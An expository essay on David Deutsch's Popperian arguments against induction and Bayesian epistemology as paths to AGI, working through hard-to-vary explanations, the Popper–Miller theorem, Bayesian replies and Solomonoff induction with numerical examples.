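# David Deutsch's Popperian critique of induction and Bayesianism as routes to AGI

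## Popper's rejection of induction and what Deutsch adds to it

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computation, the theory of computers that exploit quantum effects. He has also spent decades defending the theory of knowledge developed by the Austrian-born philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) and applying it to minds and machines.

The most disputed of these conclusions concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deutsch uses the term for a program that can create new explanations as people do, whereas many AI researchers use it for a system that matches people across most tasks. He argues that nobody will build such a program by fitting patterns to ever more data, or by having a machine attach probabilities to its beliefs, because knowledge does not grow in either way. In a 2012 essay for *Aeon*, which the Oxford Martin School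 (2012) published in abridged form, he called the development of AGI "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology". His argument therefore starts with the question of what anyone can learn from experience.

Deutsch initially accepted induction. He told the podcaster Joe Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that as a student at Cambridge he had read Bertrand Russell and written an essay on the importance of doing induction right. He sent it to his college tutor, a historian, who asked whether "that Popper chappy" hadn't proved induction wrong. Deutsch then bought a Popper book, and he estimated that he needed about four years and several more books to really understand the position.

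### The problem of induction

Induction is the supposed process of deriving or supporting general theories from repeated observations. In the standard example, people have seen the sun rise on every clear morning when they looked, and they conclude that it will rise tomorrow. This conclusion cannot be deduced from the observations, because any number of past sunrises is logically compatible with the sun not rising tomorrow.

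One attempt to justify induction adds a premise, a "principle of induction", that the future resembles the past. Popper, in *The Problem of Induction*, drew on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume to argue that this fails. The principle would have to be a universal statement. If experience supports it, that support is inductive and needs a further principle, and so on without end. Weakening the conclusion from "the sun will rise" to "the sun will probably rise" leaves the inference just as unjustified.

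Popper denied that science needs inductive inference. He held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, in which people guess theories, test them and argue against them, and drop the ones that fail. In *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, the philosopher of science John D. Norton describes the result as a scientific rationality that uses only deductive inference. Deduction is enough because refutation and support are not symmetrical. One morning without a sunrise contradicts the theory that the sun rises every day, but a million sunrises do not establish it. A theory that survives its tests is still a guess that nobody has yet refuted.

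Accumulating observations does not make a theory scientific. In *Science as Falsification*, Popper gave the example of astrology, which has a "stupendous mass of empirical evidence based on observation" from horoscopes and biographies but is still not a science.

Popper's view raises the question of why anyone should act on a theory that has nothing in its favour. Deutsch told Walker that he stays off the motorway because the theory that he would be safe there looks false. He might be wrong, but he thinks it irrational to act on a theory merely because it might be true. Philosophers who want to keep some notion of justified belief find this inadequate. They argue that if surviving criticism is a reason to rely on a theory, it seems to be a form of support, and if it is not a reason, Popper's position is hard to distinguish from scepticism. Deutsch thinks the first option is harmless, because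 one can prefer a theory to its known rivals without holding that it is true or probable.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) goes beyond the logical gap in induction and argues that critics who dwell on it concede too much. They accept that science predicts experiences from other experiences, although astrophysics is mostly about things nobody has experienced, such as the inside of a star. They also accept that science predicts a future that resembles the past. But people had only ever experienced falling before they understood flight, and then they flew. Even the sunrise varies, since from orbit it can come every ninety minutes. An inductivist may reply that the future still resembles the past in obeying the same laws. Deutsch thinks this reply is empty because any proposed law, true or false, implies that past and future are alike in obeying it.

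### Explanations that are hard to vary

If theories are guesses, we need a way to tell the good ones from the endless supply of bad ones. Popper relied mainly on testability. Deutsch thinks testability is too weak, because a prophet who announces that the sun will go out next Tuesday has a testable theory, and when Tuesday passes he can make another one by changing the date.

Deutsch thinks the missing element is explanation, a statement of what exists in the world and how it brings about what we observe. In conversation with the investor Naval Ravikant, he described this as one of the "footnotes" he had added to Popper. He said that finding good explanations is the purpose of science, not just a help in making discoveries. For him, a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for what it explains.

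Deutsch works through the example of the seasons. In the Greek myth, Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, goddess of spring. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the earth, negotiates her release, but Persephone must marry Hades and eat a magic seed that compels her to visit him once a year. While Persephone is away, Demeter is sad and commands the world to turn cold.

The myth is a testable explanation. If Demeter's sadness causes winter, the whole Earth should turn cold at once, while in fact Australia is warm when Greece is cold. But nothing about winter requires a seed, a contract or Persephone. Deutsch invents a rival myth in which Persephone escapes and takes revenge each spring by raiding the underworld and cooling its caverns, which drives hot air up into our world. This myth fits the seasons just as well, though its claims are nearly the opposite. And if the Greeks had learned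 about Australia, they could have replied that Demeter banishes warmth only from her own vicinity, and that it has to go somewhere, so it goes south.

In the modern account of the seasons, the Earth spins on an axis that is tilted relative to the plane of its orbit and points in a constant direction as the Earth goes round. For half the year the northern hemisphere leans towards the sun, whose rays strike it more directly and deliver more heat to each square metre, while the south gets them at a slant. Six months later the positions are reversed. The parts of this explanation are hard to replace. The moon cannot stand in for the sun, because its position in the sky does not repeat once a year and because the explanation depends on the sun's heat. A sun god's moods would explain nothing further. Deutsch says that defenders of the tilt theory would have had "nowhere to go" if travellers had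 found that both hemispheres had the same seasons at the same time.

The same rigidity gives the axis-tilt theory of the seasons what Deutsch calls reach, the ability to solve problems beyond the ones it was made for. An ancient astronomer who had never left the Mediterranean could have worked out from the tilt that the seasons far to the south are opposite to his own. Suppose he disliked that conclusion and amended the theory so that the seasons follow the tilt in the known world but everywhere else come at the same time as at home. The amended theory fits all his observations, but it denies that the tilt causes seasons anywhere, even at home, so it explains nothing. Deutsch replaces induction with reach. Nobody has to extrapolate the tilt theory from Greece to Australia, because it was about the whole planet from the start.

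Deutsch denies that all this is just Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation. "Demeter did it" is about as simple as an explanation can be, but it is compatible with any observation.

Walker asked by what standard an explanation counts as hard to vary. Deutsch answered that the standard is ultimately whether the proposed alternatives have failed, and whether critics have also refuted their underlying assumptions, so that a small adjustment will not rescue them. For example, someone could say that the Earth is flat and looks round because light travels in curves, but this would undermine many other explanations, which the flat-earther has not addressed and does not seem able to address.

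In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) acknowledges that the standard for a good explanation is relative to what people know at the time. He writes that "we shall not need precise criteria here" and gives three marks of a bad explanation: it seems not to account for what it should explain, it seems to conflict with explanations that are otherwise good, or it could easily be adapted to account for anything. He also allows that a good explanation may be less true than a bad one.

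For many purposes, scientists can choose between explanations without a scale for measuring how easy each one is to vary. Deutsch observes that they rarely have more than one good explanation of the same thing. When neutrinos appeared to outrun light, for example, nobody came up with a good explanation in terms of new physics, and a poorly attached optical cable turned out to be the cause.

Deutsch's criterion that a good explanation is "hard to vary" falls short as a measure. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, a sympathetic attempt to use the idea, noted that nobody had formalised it. He also pointed out that "hard to vary" makes sense only relative to a restricted class of permitted variants, because enough additions and deletions can turn any explanation into any other. Elton suggested two measurements. One counts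 how many different models fit the same data equally well, but he knew of no easy way to compute it. The other is the length of the shortest program that would adapt a model to new data, which no program can compute in general and which must be approximated in practice. Two competent people who disagree about which changes are "easy" still have only argument to settle the matter. Deutsch may not mind, since he thinks no method certifies theories anyway, but this is a problem for anyone who hopes to program the criterion.

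### Bayes' theorem and Bayesian epistemology

The main rival to this picture attaches numbers to theories. It takes its name from Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that gives the chance of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the chance that the hypothesis is true, before considering the evidence, and P(E | H) is the chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall chance of the evidence, the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over every hypothesis being considered.

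Suppose a bag holds 100 coins, of which 99 are fair and one has heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it five times and gets five heads. The chance of drawing the two-headed coin and getting five heads is 0.01, since that coin always lands heads. The chance of drawing a fair coin and getting five heads is 0.99 × 1/32, or about 0.031. The chance that the drawn coin is the two-headed one is therefore 0.01 divided by the sum of these, 0.041, or about 24%. After ten heads it would be about 91%.

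Deutsch doesn't object to any of this. "Bayes' theorem is true enough," he told Walker. He objects to Bayesian epistemology, the view that rational belief consists of credences (degrees of belief, expressed as numbers from 0 to 1) that obey the probability rules and change according to Bayes' theorem. In the coin example, the bag supplies the starting numbers and the full list of possibilities, but nothing supplies them for a theory such as that stars run on nuclear fusion. Under Bayesian epistemology, credence in such a theory still rises with confirming instances and falls with counterexamples, which Deutsch calls "inductivism with a particular measure of how strongly you believe a theory". He also denies that theories have probabilities at all, partly on the basis of a theorem that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in the 1980s.

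The label is partly fair, because Bayesians hold that evidence can support a general theory, which Popper denied. But Bayes' theorem contains no assumption that the future resembles the past. Evidence raises the credence of a hypothesis only when that hypothesis made the evidence more likely than the alternatives did on average. A Bayesian can also accept much of Popper. If a theory rules out something that then happens, its P(E | H) is zero and its credence drops to zero, whereas a successful prediction usually raises its credence only part of the way to one.

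The LessWrong post *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* gives a Bayesian reading of "hard to vary". A theory that could accommodate anything has to spread its probability over many possible outcomes, so it gains little support from whichever one occurs. The tilt theory of the seasons puts nearly all its probability on one outcome. This explains why being easy to patch after learning that Australia's seasons are reversed counts against the Demeter myth. It does not cover the choice between a version in which Persephone is released and one in which she escapes, because both give the same observations the same probability. For that case, a Bayesian has to assign each version a tiny credence before seeing the evidence, because so many others are equally good.

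### The calendar example

In the Aeon essay, Deutsch uses a recollection to argue against induction. On thousands of consecutive occasions, he had seen calendars on which the year began with 19, without exception. When the year first began with 20, he was not surprised. Deutsch's earlier version adds that he expected 17,000 years to pass before anyone saw a 19 there again. If repetition had shaped his expectations, he should have been almost certain of another 19.

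Readers of the essay on LessWrong, a web forum where Bayesian epistemology has many adherents, thought this argument refuted only a very naive kind of statistics. A learner that had seen only a string of 19s would expect another, but people can also draw on language, images, arithmetic and everything they heard at school. One reader argued that a learner shown only the years 1990 to 1999 has no reason to expect a change, but that one shown every year from 1900 to 1999 could notice that the digits run in a cycle, and that a digit goes up by one when its neighbour on the right passes from 9 to 0. It could then rate 2000 as a plausible next date.

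A Popperian can answer with the same reader's example. The reader pointed out that the century of dates also fits a rule on which 1999 is followed by 1900, and some computer programs that stored years as two digits did behave this way. The two rules agree on every date before 2000, so reading the calendar every second instead of every day would not help to tell them apart.

Bayes' theorem leads to the same result. Both rules predicted every observed date with certainty, so a learner that began by favouring the first rule nine to one would still favour it nine to one after a hundred years. Other data can shift those odds, such as page numbers going from 199 to 200, but only if the learner already has the idea that years are a count like any other. The same problem arises with lessons at school. The essay quotes Popper's remark that "there is no such thing as instruction from without", which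 here means that the pupil has to guess the teacher's rule and correct the guess when it fails.

Deutsch is right that repetition alone does not determine what to expect, and a careful Bayesian has no reason to disagree. But he has not shown that a Bayesian learner would have been surprised on 1 January 2000. His critics on LessWrong established that a learner with counting among its hypotheses, and a reasonable starting credence in it, would have expected the 20 as he did. The appeal to wider data does not explain how counting became one of the hypotheses, and a commenter on *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* conceded that Bayesians tend to be incurious about where hypotheses come from. Solomonoff induction, the most ambitious Bayesian reply, starts with every computer program able to produce the data among its hypotheses, but no computer can carry out the calculation it requires.

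## Deutsch's arguments that theories do not have probabilities

Deutsch thinks that even a learner that had every relevant hypothesis from the start would go wrong if it gave them probabilities and tried to raise the probability of the true one. In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, a short post on his website, he attacks two claims. The first is that science does, or should, try to increase our credence in true theories, and the second is that a rational thinker's credences obey the rules of probability. Someone can hold the second claim without the first, which limits how much his arguments achieve.

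### Negations explain nothing

Deutsch argues that what science tries to maximise is not a probability. His example is the theory that the sun runs on nuclear fusion, which explains why the sun shines. Its negation, that the sun does not run on nuclear fusion, explains nothing. Suppose (implausibly, Deutsch says) that one could measure what science tries to maximise, and that the fusion theory had an amount q of it. The negation should then have none. But if q were a probability, the negation would have to have 1 − q, so a theory that scored 0.3 would have a negation that scored 0.7.

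Bayesians can accept this conclusion, because credence measures how strongly someone believes a statement, not how valuable the statement is. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance must give dry weather 70%, but these probabilities don't measure how interesting either outcome would be. Similarly, a physicist can value a theory for what it would explain if true and still think it is probably false.

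The argument does succeed against anyone who thinks scientists should aim only for high credence, since the easiest way to get it is to say very little. For example, "The sun runs on something" is practically certain. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories that say a lot cannot also be seeking high probability. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes the passage in its review of the problem. Deutsch gave a historical version of the point in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, where the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed him from the Bayesian side. An ellipse is a special case of an epicycle, a path made of circles turning on circles, so the epicycle theory of the planets cannot be less probable than the ellipse theory. Galileo nevertheless preferred plain circles, the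 least probable of the three, because a circle leaves less to explain, whereas an ellipse raises the question of why it is stretched by that particular amount.

*Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) recounts a more drastic argument by Popper. He held that a universal law has a starting probability of zero, which Bayes' theorem can never raise because it works by multiplying the starting probability. But a Bayesian can start above zero by listing the candidate laws and giving them credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to one.

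Another reply to Deutsch's negation argument is that "not fusion" means all of fusion's rivals, such as chemical burning and gravitational contraction, and that Bayes' theorem compares fusion with each of them. Bayesians normally work this way, but the reply does not fully answer him, because the negation also covers theories that nobody has thought of. Deutsch told Carroll that we learn nothing about quantum gravity by denying Einstein's account of gravity. His proof was that physicists still have no working theory of quantum gravity. A Bayesian can set aside some credence for "something else", but using the theorem also requires the chance of the evidence if "something else" is true, and I know of no way to compute that for unformulated theories.

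### False theories that contain knowledge

Deutsch's other two arguments start from the state of physics. The first is that quantum theory and general relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet someone who knows both understands far more of the world than someone who knows neither. The second is that anyone who expects, as Popper did, that later theories will replace all our best ones must believe that the present ones are false. Their negations would then be true, yet the false theories contain our deepest knowledge of physics.

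Deutsch told Carroll that he thinks both theories are definitely false but has "a very high credence for both of them", so his credences do not obey the probability rules. He added that under those rules one credence would have to be one minus the other. This is a mistake, because two inconsistent theories can both be false, so their credences need only add up to one or less. Two very high credences would still break that rule.

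Bayesians usually answer by separating exact from approximate truth. The claim that general relativity is exactly true everywhere may deserve a credence near zero, but the claim that it is approximately correct for planets and clocks may deserve 0.99, and so may the claim that quantum theory is approximately correct for atoms. The two approximate claims do not conflict, and the probability that both hold is at least 0.98. Deutsch accepts the physics behind this answer, and told Carroll that both theories are extremely good approximations where physicists want to apply them.

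Whether the answer gives up explanation for prediction depends on what "approximately correct" means. If it means that a theory's predictions are nearly right, the 0.99 applies to a forecast of instrument readings and not to the theory's explanation. For example, Newton's theory of gravity makes very accurate predictions for most of the planets, but it explains their orbits by a force that acts instantly across empty space, and general relativity has no such force. A Bayesian can instead say that a theory is approximately right about what exists. This keeps the explanation, but she then needs some way to say how close one account of reality is to another.

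Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks this difficulty is fundamental. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), he argues that credences attach to statements that are either true or false, whereas scientists mostly work with models that are true to varying degrees. He writes that it would be absurd to call general relativity simply false. Newton's mechanics is further from the truth than general relativity, but much closer than Aristotle's. Ngo admits that nobody can yet define such degrees of truth. Popper's attempt failed on technical grounds.

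Ngo also doubts that Bayesian measures of evidence fit scientific discovery. One "bit" of evidence rules out half the possibilities. If everyone with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit on how to unify quantum theory and relativity, physicists would have solved the problem long ago. Almost all the work is in building the models. He concludes that Bayesianism describes a special case, in which people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is precisely true.

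Ngo concedes a good deal to Deutsch here, but thinks that Deutsch and Popper discard too much, including induction. Bayesians in the comments conceded less. One pointed out that the error in Ngo's example of a shop "500 meters away" is a distance, not a degree of truth, and added that Bayesians already evaluate statements inside a larger model. That works for the shop, but it is harder to say what units would measure the error in Newton's force.

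### The Popper–Miller theorem

The arguments so far do not show a problem with credences themselves. For that, Deutsch relies on a theorem from Popper and Miller's two-page *Nature* paper, *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983). They assume for the sake of argument that hypotheses have probabilities, and work out how evidence changes those probabilities.

They measure the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h by the change in h's probability, P(h | e) − P(h). They then split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not e". If both are true, h must be true, because e and "not e" cannot both hold.

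The statement "h or e" follows from e, so its probability rises to 1 once e is known, a gain of 1 − P(h or e).

The statement "h or not e" is false only if e is true and h is false, so its probability starts at 1 − P(e) × (1 − P(h | e)). Once e is known, the statement is true only if h is true, so its probability becomes P(h | e). The change is −(1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e)).

The probabilities of the two statements add up to 1 + P(h) beforehand and to 1 + P(h | e) afterwards, so the two changes add up to the support for h:

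P(h | e) − P(h) = [1 − P(h or e)] − (1 − P(e)) × (1 − P(h | e))

The last term counts against h unless the evidence was certain beforehand or makes h certain. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, h is "six" and e is "even":

| Statement | Rolls that make it true | Before | After "even" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |
| Six or even | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Six or odd | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |

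The support of 1/6 is a gain of 1/2 minus a loss of 1/3. Likewise, in the example of the bag of coins, five heads raised the probability of the two-headed coin by 0.234, which is a gain of 0.959 minus a loss of 0.725.

Popper and Miller regard the losing statement as the inductive part of h. It is the least one must add to e to get h, and it shares no consequences with e except logical truths. It therefore seems to contain everything in h that goes beyond the evidence, which is what induction is supposed to support. Martin and colleagues report that Popper and Miller called the result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability". Deutsch stressed to Carroll that the result holds whatever credences one starts with.

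Critics can accept the algebra, but they dispute the claim that "h or not e" captures what goes beyond the evidence. For example, the statement that the roll is greater than three follows from "six" but not from "even", so in the ordinary sense it goes beyond the evidence. Yet the evidence raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Neither half of the split, "six or even" or "six or odd", implies this statement on its own. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* makes the same objection with Pythagoras' theorem, which needs both Euclid's parallel postulate and his other axioms. It also cites a 1994 verdict that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" this step of the proof.

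Popper and Miller answered that evidence raises the probability of such a statement only when the evidence and the statement share a consequence. For example, "greater than three" and "even" both imply that the roll is not a one. This is correct, but Intellectual Mathematics observes that it is a different and much easier theorem. It does not show that evidence counts against whatever goes beyond that evidence.

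*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) traces the theorem to a simpler fact. Suppose that the support for a hypothesis is the sum of the support for a deductive part and for a remainder, and that the deductive part gets at least as much support as the whole. Then, by subtraction, the remainder cannot get positive support, however support is measured. The paradox of the title is that evidence can support a theory and count against something the theory implies. For example, "six" implies "six or odd", but learning that a die roll is even raises the probability of "six" and lowers the probability of "six or odd".

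Deutsch now treats this as the key to the theorem. He illustrated it for Carroll with a woman called Linda, whom we see going to work at a bank every day. Suppose we first gave a probability of 0.5 to her being a feminist and 0.1 to her being a banker, and thought that 30% of bankers like her are feminists. Seeing her go to work raises our credence that she is a banker and a feminist from 0.03 to about 0.3. That statement implies that she is a feminist, but our credence that she is a feminist falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. Carroll did not see the force of this, because the same evidence also supports "banker and not a feminist".

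Carroll is right that the probability rules give a sensible answer about Linda. The mistake is to assume that evidence for a theory is evidence for everything the theory implies. That assumption is tempting in science because theories imply predictions. A long run of sunrises can raise credence in "the sun always rises" without raising credence in a sunrise tomorrow, because it equally favours "the sun rises until today and then stops". Whether it raises credence in a sunrise tomorrow depends on the starting credences, which do not come from the observed sunrises.

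### Popper's ideas in Bayesian terms

Some Bayesians claim that they can keep what is right in Popper. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, a tutorial by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety writer who founded LessWrong, treats falsification as a special case of the theorem. A failed prediction still counts against a theory more than a successful one counts for it, even when the theory makes the result likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose a theory gives a result a probability of 0.99, its only rival gives it 0.5, and the two theories start out equally probable. If the result does not occur, credence in the theory falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. If it does occur, credence rises to about 0.66, whereas Popper denied that a successful prediction supports a theory at all.

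*Yudkowsky on Popper* (2017), a reply on the Popperian blog Conjectures and Refutations, complains that Yudkowsky ignores Popper's arguments against inductive probability. One of them is that we need an explanation to tell us what counts as repeating the same experiment, and induction cannot provide that explanation. The complaint is fair. If theories have credences, confirmation is unavoidable, because if failing a test would lower a theory's credence, passing must raise it. But this argument cannot persuade someone who denies that theories have credences.

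One can also use Bayesian statistics without accepting Bayesian epistemology. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) wrote that for him falsification is about "plots and predictive checks" and not about the probabilities of candidate models. He gave the example of a model he had fitted with Gary King, which assumed that a treatment's effect was the gap between two lines. When they graphed the data, the untreated cases had a much steeper slope than the treated ones, so the model made no sense and they had to devise a better one. Updating credences among models that all shared the faulty assumption would not have revealed the problem.

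In the Bayesian version of "hard to vary", a rigid theory can quickly gain on a flexible one. If the rigid theory gave the observed result a probability of 0.9 and the flexible one gave it 0.1, the odds shift toward the rigid theory by a factor of nine. After two such independent results, they have shifted by a factor of eighty-one. *From Probability to Consilience* (2020) calls this kind of precision "power" and lists it among several explanatory virtues that it expresses in probabilities. For example, an explanation of a patient's illness that allows almost any temperature has little power.

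A Bayesian cannot use precision to choose between theories that predicted the evidence equally well, such as the two calendar rules or the two Persephone myths, and has to rely on starting credences instead.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge accounts of the inner workings of neural networks, combines both considerations by scoring an explanation as the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. It calls an explanation hard to vary if its score is a local maximum, meaning that no small edit improves it. The score has the same form as a Bayesian calculation in which more complex theories start with lower credence. The paper partly supplies the formal definition that Elton found missing in 2020, but swapping one arbitrary detail of the Persephone myth for another of equal length leaves the score unchanged, so the myth can still count as hard to vary unless the definition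 requires every small edit to lower the score.

Deutsch expects any such formula to fall short. He told Carroll that nobody can formalise explanation, because people can always invent new modes of it, just as no formal system captures every valid mathematical proof. A more immediate problem is that the calculation favours theories that assign a high probability to the observed result, whether or not they explain it. A bare formula that gives the result a probability of 0.9 gains the same nine to one as a theory that says why the result occurs.

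### Testing and acting without credences

Deutsch sets out his alternative in his paper on experimental tests. He says that a theory "expects" a result if any other result would make the theory problematic, meaning that it would reveal an apparent flaw. In his view, a flaw alone does not refute a theory, and scientists should consider the theory refuted, only tentatively, when a rival theory gives a good explanation of everything the flawed one was supposed to explain.

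Suppose one theory predicts that an experiment will always give result A, and another predicts only that A, B, C and so on are all possible. Result B would contradict the first theory. If the result is always A, the second theory has made no false prediction, but it leaves the pattern unexplained while its rival explains it, so Deutsch counts the second theory as refuted. Its defenders could attribute the pattern to coincidence, but they could explain any result that way.

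Deutsch needs this result to defend Everettian, or many-worlds, quantum theory, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens to some copy of the observer. Critics had argued that no experiment could test such a theory.

In *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, the philosopher Darren Bradley (2017) argues that the method is circular. A theory on which everything possible happens implies that A happens, so Bradley asks why it fails to explain A. Deutsch answers that the theory does not account for A, but Bradley cannot see how accounting for something differs from explaining it. The objection is strongest for the many-worlds theory, where even an unbroken run of A is certain to happen somewhere. It is weaker for a theory on which only one result occurs each time, because "anything might happen" does not explain why A always happens.

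Bradley also argues that Bayesians can solve any problem that Popperians can. They can adopt Popper's rule by rejecting any theory that gave the evidence a probability of zero, adopt Deutsch's demand for explanations, and still have credences for the cases in between. But the credences help only if they mean something, which is the point in dispute. Bradley's argument about chance is stronger. Deutsch holds that no fundamental theory can be random, because a rule telling scientists to worry when frequencies stray from the stated probabilities is only an instruction to them. Bradley replies that such a mismatch means that reality does not fit the theory. He asks what evidence could convince Deutsch that the world is random, a question the paper leaves open.

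People also have to act before theories have been tested. Deutsch allows probabilities in decisions when a good explanation supplies them. He told Walker that astronomers can calculate the chance of a strike by an asteroid from the asteroid belt, but not by one from the distant Oort cloud. For this reason he rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. In the paper on tests he says that jurors should not assign a probability to guilt, but should convict if every explanation they can think of that clears the defendant is bad.

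Carroll pressed Deutsch on how a physics department should divide its money between rival theories of dark matter. Deutsch said that it should judge the prospects for new knowledge, the cost of each experiment and whether a test could decide between the theories. He thinks expected-value calculations are no use because the best outcome of an experiment is one nobody foresaw, so nobody could have given it a probability.

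This is reasonable advice for research, where one can often wait or fund both sides. It is less helpful when delaying amounts to choosing one of the options. Suppose engineers have two good explanations for the cracks in a bridge, one of which implies that it will soon collapse. If closing the bridge costs 1 million and a collapse would cost 100 million, a Bayesian who counts only those costs will close it if her credence in the explanation that implies collapse is above 1%. Deutsch can object that no fact about the bridge determines her credence. But he too has to decide whether to close it, and he can't decide by the rule "act on the best explanation" when there are two.

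## Whether learning from data can produce new explanations

Engineers can't choose between two explanations of the cracks in a bridge until someone has thought of them. Deutsch's argument about AGI concerns how explanations are thought of in the first place. He made the argument in the 2012 *Aeon* essay and returned to it in his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*.

He doesn't argue that machines cannot think. The laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, to emulate anything that a physical object does, and a brain is a physical object. So some program must be able to do what people do. Deutsch asks how anyone could come to write it, and his argument has three premises:

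1. An AGI is a program that can create new explanations.
2. Bayesian updating cannot create them, because it only fine-tunes guesses that already exist or chooses among them.
3. Nobody can specify this ability by its outputs, so programmers cannot produce it by training a program towards a testable objective.

Deutsch concludes that a philosophical theory of creativity has to come first. In the Oxford Martin School version of the essay, he writes that without Popper's theory of knowledge "one cannot even begin to guess what detailed functionality must be achieved".

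### Explanation and prediction

The premise that an AGI creates explanations is partly a definition, but Deutsch also puts explanation at the centre of intelligence because he thinks people need it to learn from each other. Our distant ancestors learned from their elders how to make clothes and campfires. Someone who watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather kindling can't learn to make fire just by copying the movements. The learner has to guess what each action is for and correct the guess when it is wrong. On this view, people also rely on explanations whenever they pick up a language or a custom.

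The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who replied to the *Aeon* essay in 2012, agreed that explanations matter but thought they matter because they improve prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) go further in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, arguing that people find models satisfying but only predictions count from a purely practical point of view, because decisions depend on them. Deutsch thinks prediction is a tiny part of thinking, because people also think about right and wrong, fiction, infinity and thought itself.

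The two sides are closer than this suggests. A harbour master with a long table of past tides can predict the next high tide without knowing why tides occur, but someone who knows that the moon's gravity raises them can also work out what would happen if the moon were further away. Goertzel can count that as one more prediction. Elton similarly equates Deutsch's "reach" with the range of situations in which a model predicts accurately. But some items on Deutsch's list, such as the idea that it can be wrong to obey an instinct, are not predictions.

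Deutsch also holds that anyone who can create explanations can, in principle, create any explanation. Dwarkesh Patel (2022), a podcaster, objected in the essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* that this hypothesis "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In *David Deutsch*, an interview from the same month, Patel described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps on a door handle, though it has never seen another cat do so. He thought this looked like a conjecture followed by a test. If creativity comes in degrees, programs might acquire it gradually.

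Deutsch answered that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for turning unfamiliar circumstances into suitable behaviour. A wolf chasing a rabbit has likewise never seen that exact pattern of trees. He did not call this creativity, because another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He attributed differences between people mostly to culture and to what they want to learn.

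Deutsch's test for creativity fails to separate wolves from people. He allows in the 2019 essay that an AGI could be a deterministic program, and two copies of such a program would also do the same thing in the same circumstances. Asking where the knowledge came from, as he also does, works better. Evolution put the wolf's knowledge into its genes, whereas people created the knowledge of fire-making by thinking. For the cat, this leaves a factual question about how much knowledge its genes had already supplied. Deutsch offered a guess, saying he could easily imagine that a program for jumping onto branches would also work on handles.

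### Updating on a short list

A coin shows what Deutsch means when he says that updating only chooses among existing guesses. Suppose a learner considers just two possibilities, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 50% of the time, and starts with equal credence in each. Ten tosses give eight heads. If the chance of heads is θ, the probability of any particular sequence with eight heads and two tails is

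θ⁸ × (1 − θ)²

The table compares this learner with one who also considered 0.8 and started with equal credence in all three.

| Chance of heads | Probability of the sequence | Credence afterwards, two options | Credence afterwards, three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000016 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 99.8% | 12.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.0067 | not considered | 87.3% |

The first learner applied Bayes' theorem correctly and is now almost certain of 0.5, even though 0.8 makes the result nearly seven times as likely as 0.5 does. More tosses wouldn't help, since after 80 heads in 100 the learner would be even surer of 0.5, although 0.8 would make that result more than 200 million times as likely.

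A Bayesian would object that the list is too short and should include every value of θ from 0 to 1. If credence is spread evenly over those values, the probability of heads on the next toss, after *s* heads in *n* tosses, is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here that is 0.75, and nobody had to propose 0.8 as a hypothesis. But the calculation uses only the number of heads and tails. Suppose the tosses were four heads, a tail, four heads and a tail. A person might guess that every fifth toss is a tail. The learner would keep giving heads roughly the same probability on every toss, however long the pattern lasted, because none of its hypotheses describes a pattern.

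The Bayesian framework predicts very well if its list of hypotheses includes the truth and the starting credences are reasonable, but Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that it offers no rigorous general method for choosing either. In *Creative blocks*, a LessWrong discussion of the *Aeon* essay, one reader agreed with Deutsch that an AGI must draw on all possible explanations instead of fitting the parameters of a few that a programmer has written in. He still thought the conflict between Popper and Bayes was a "paper tiger".

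### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff, who founded algorithmic information theory, published a method in 1964 that does consider everything, or at least everything a computer can produce. One writes the observations as a string *x* of zeros and ones, and gives it the probability

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p))

The sum M(x) runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, so programs that contradict the data are excluded. It also leaves out programs that are just shorter ones with unnecessary bits added at the end. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts for 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

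In the coin example, the program "four heads, one tail, repeat" is short and was on the list from the start, so this learner comes to expect a tail on every fifth toss. When rules fit the data equally well, as in the calendar example, it favours the one with the shorter program, though program lengths depend on which computer the programs are written for.

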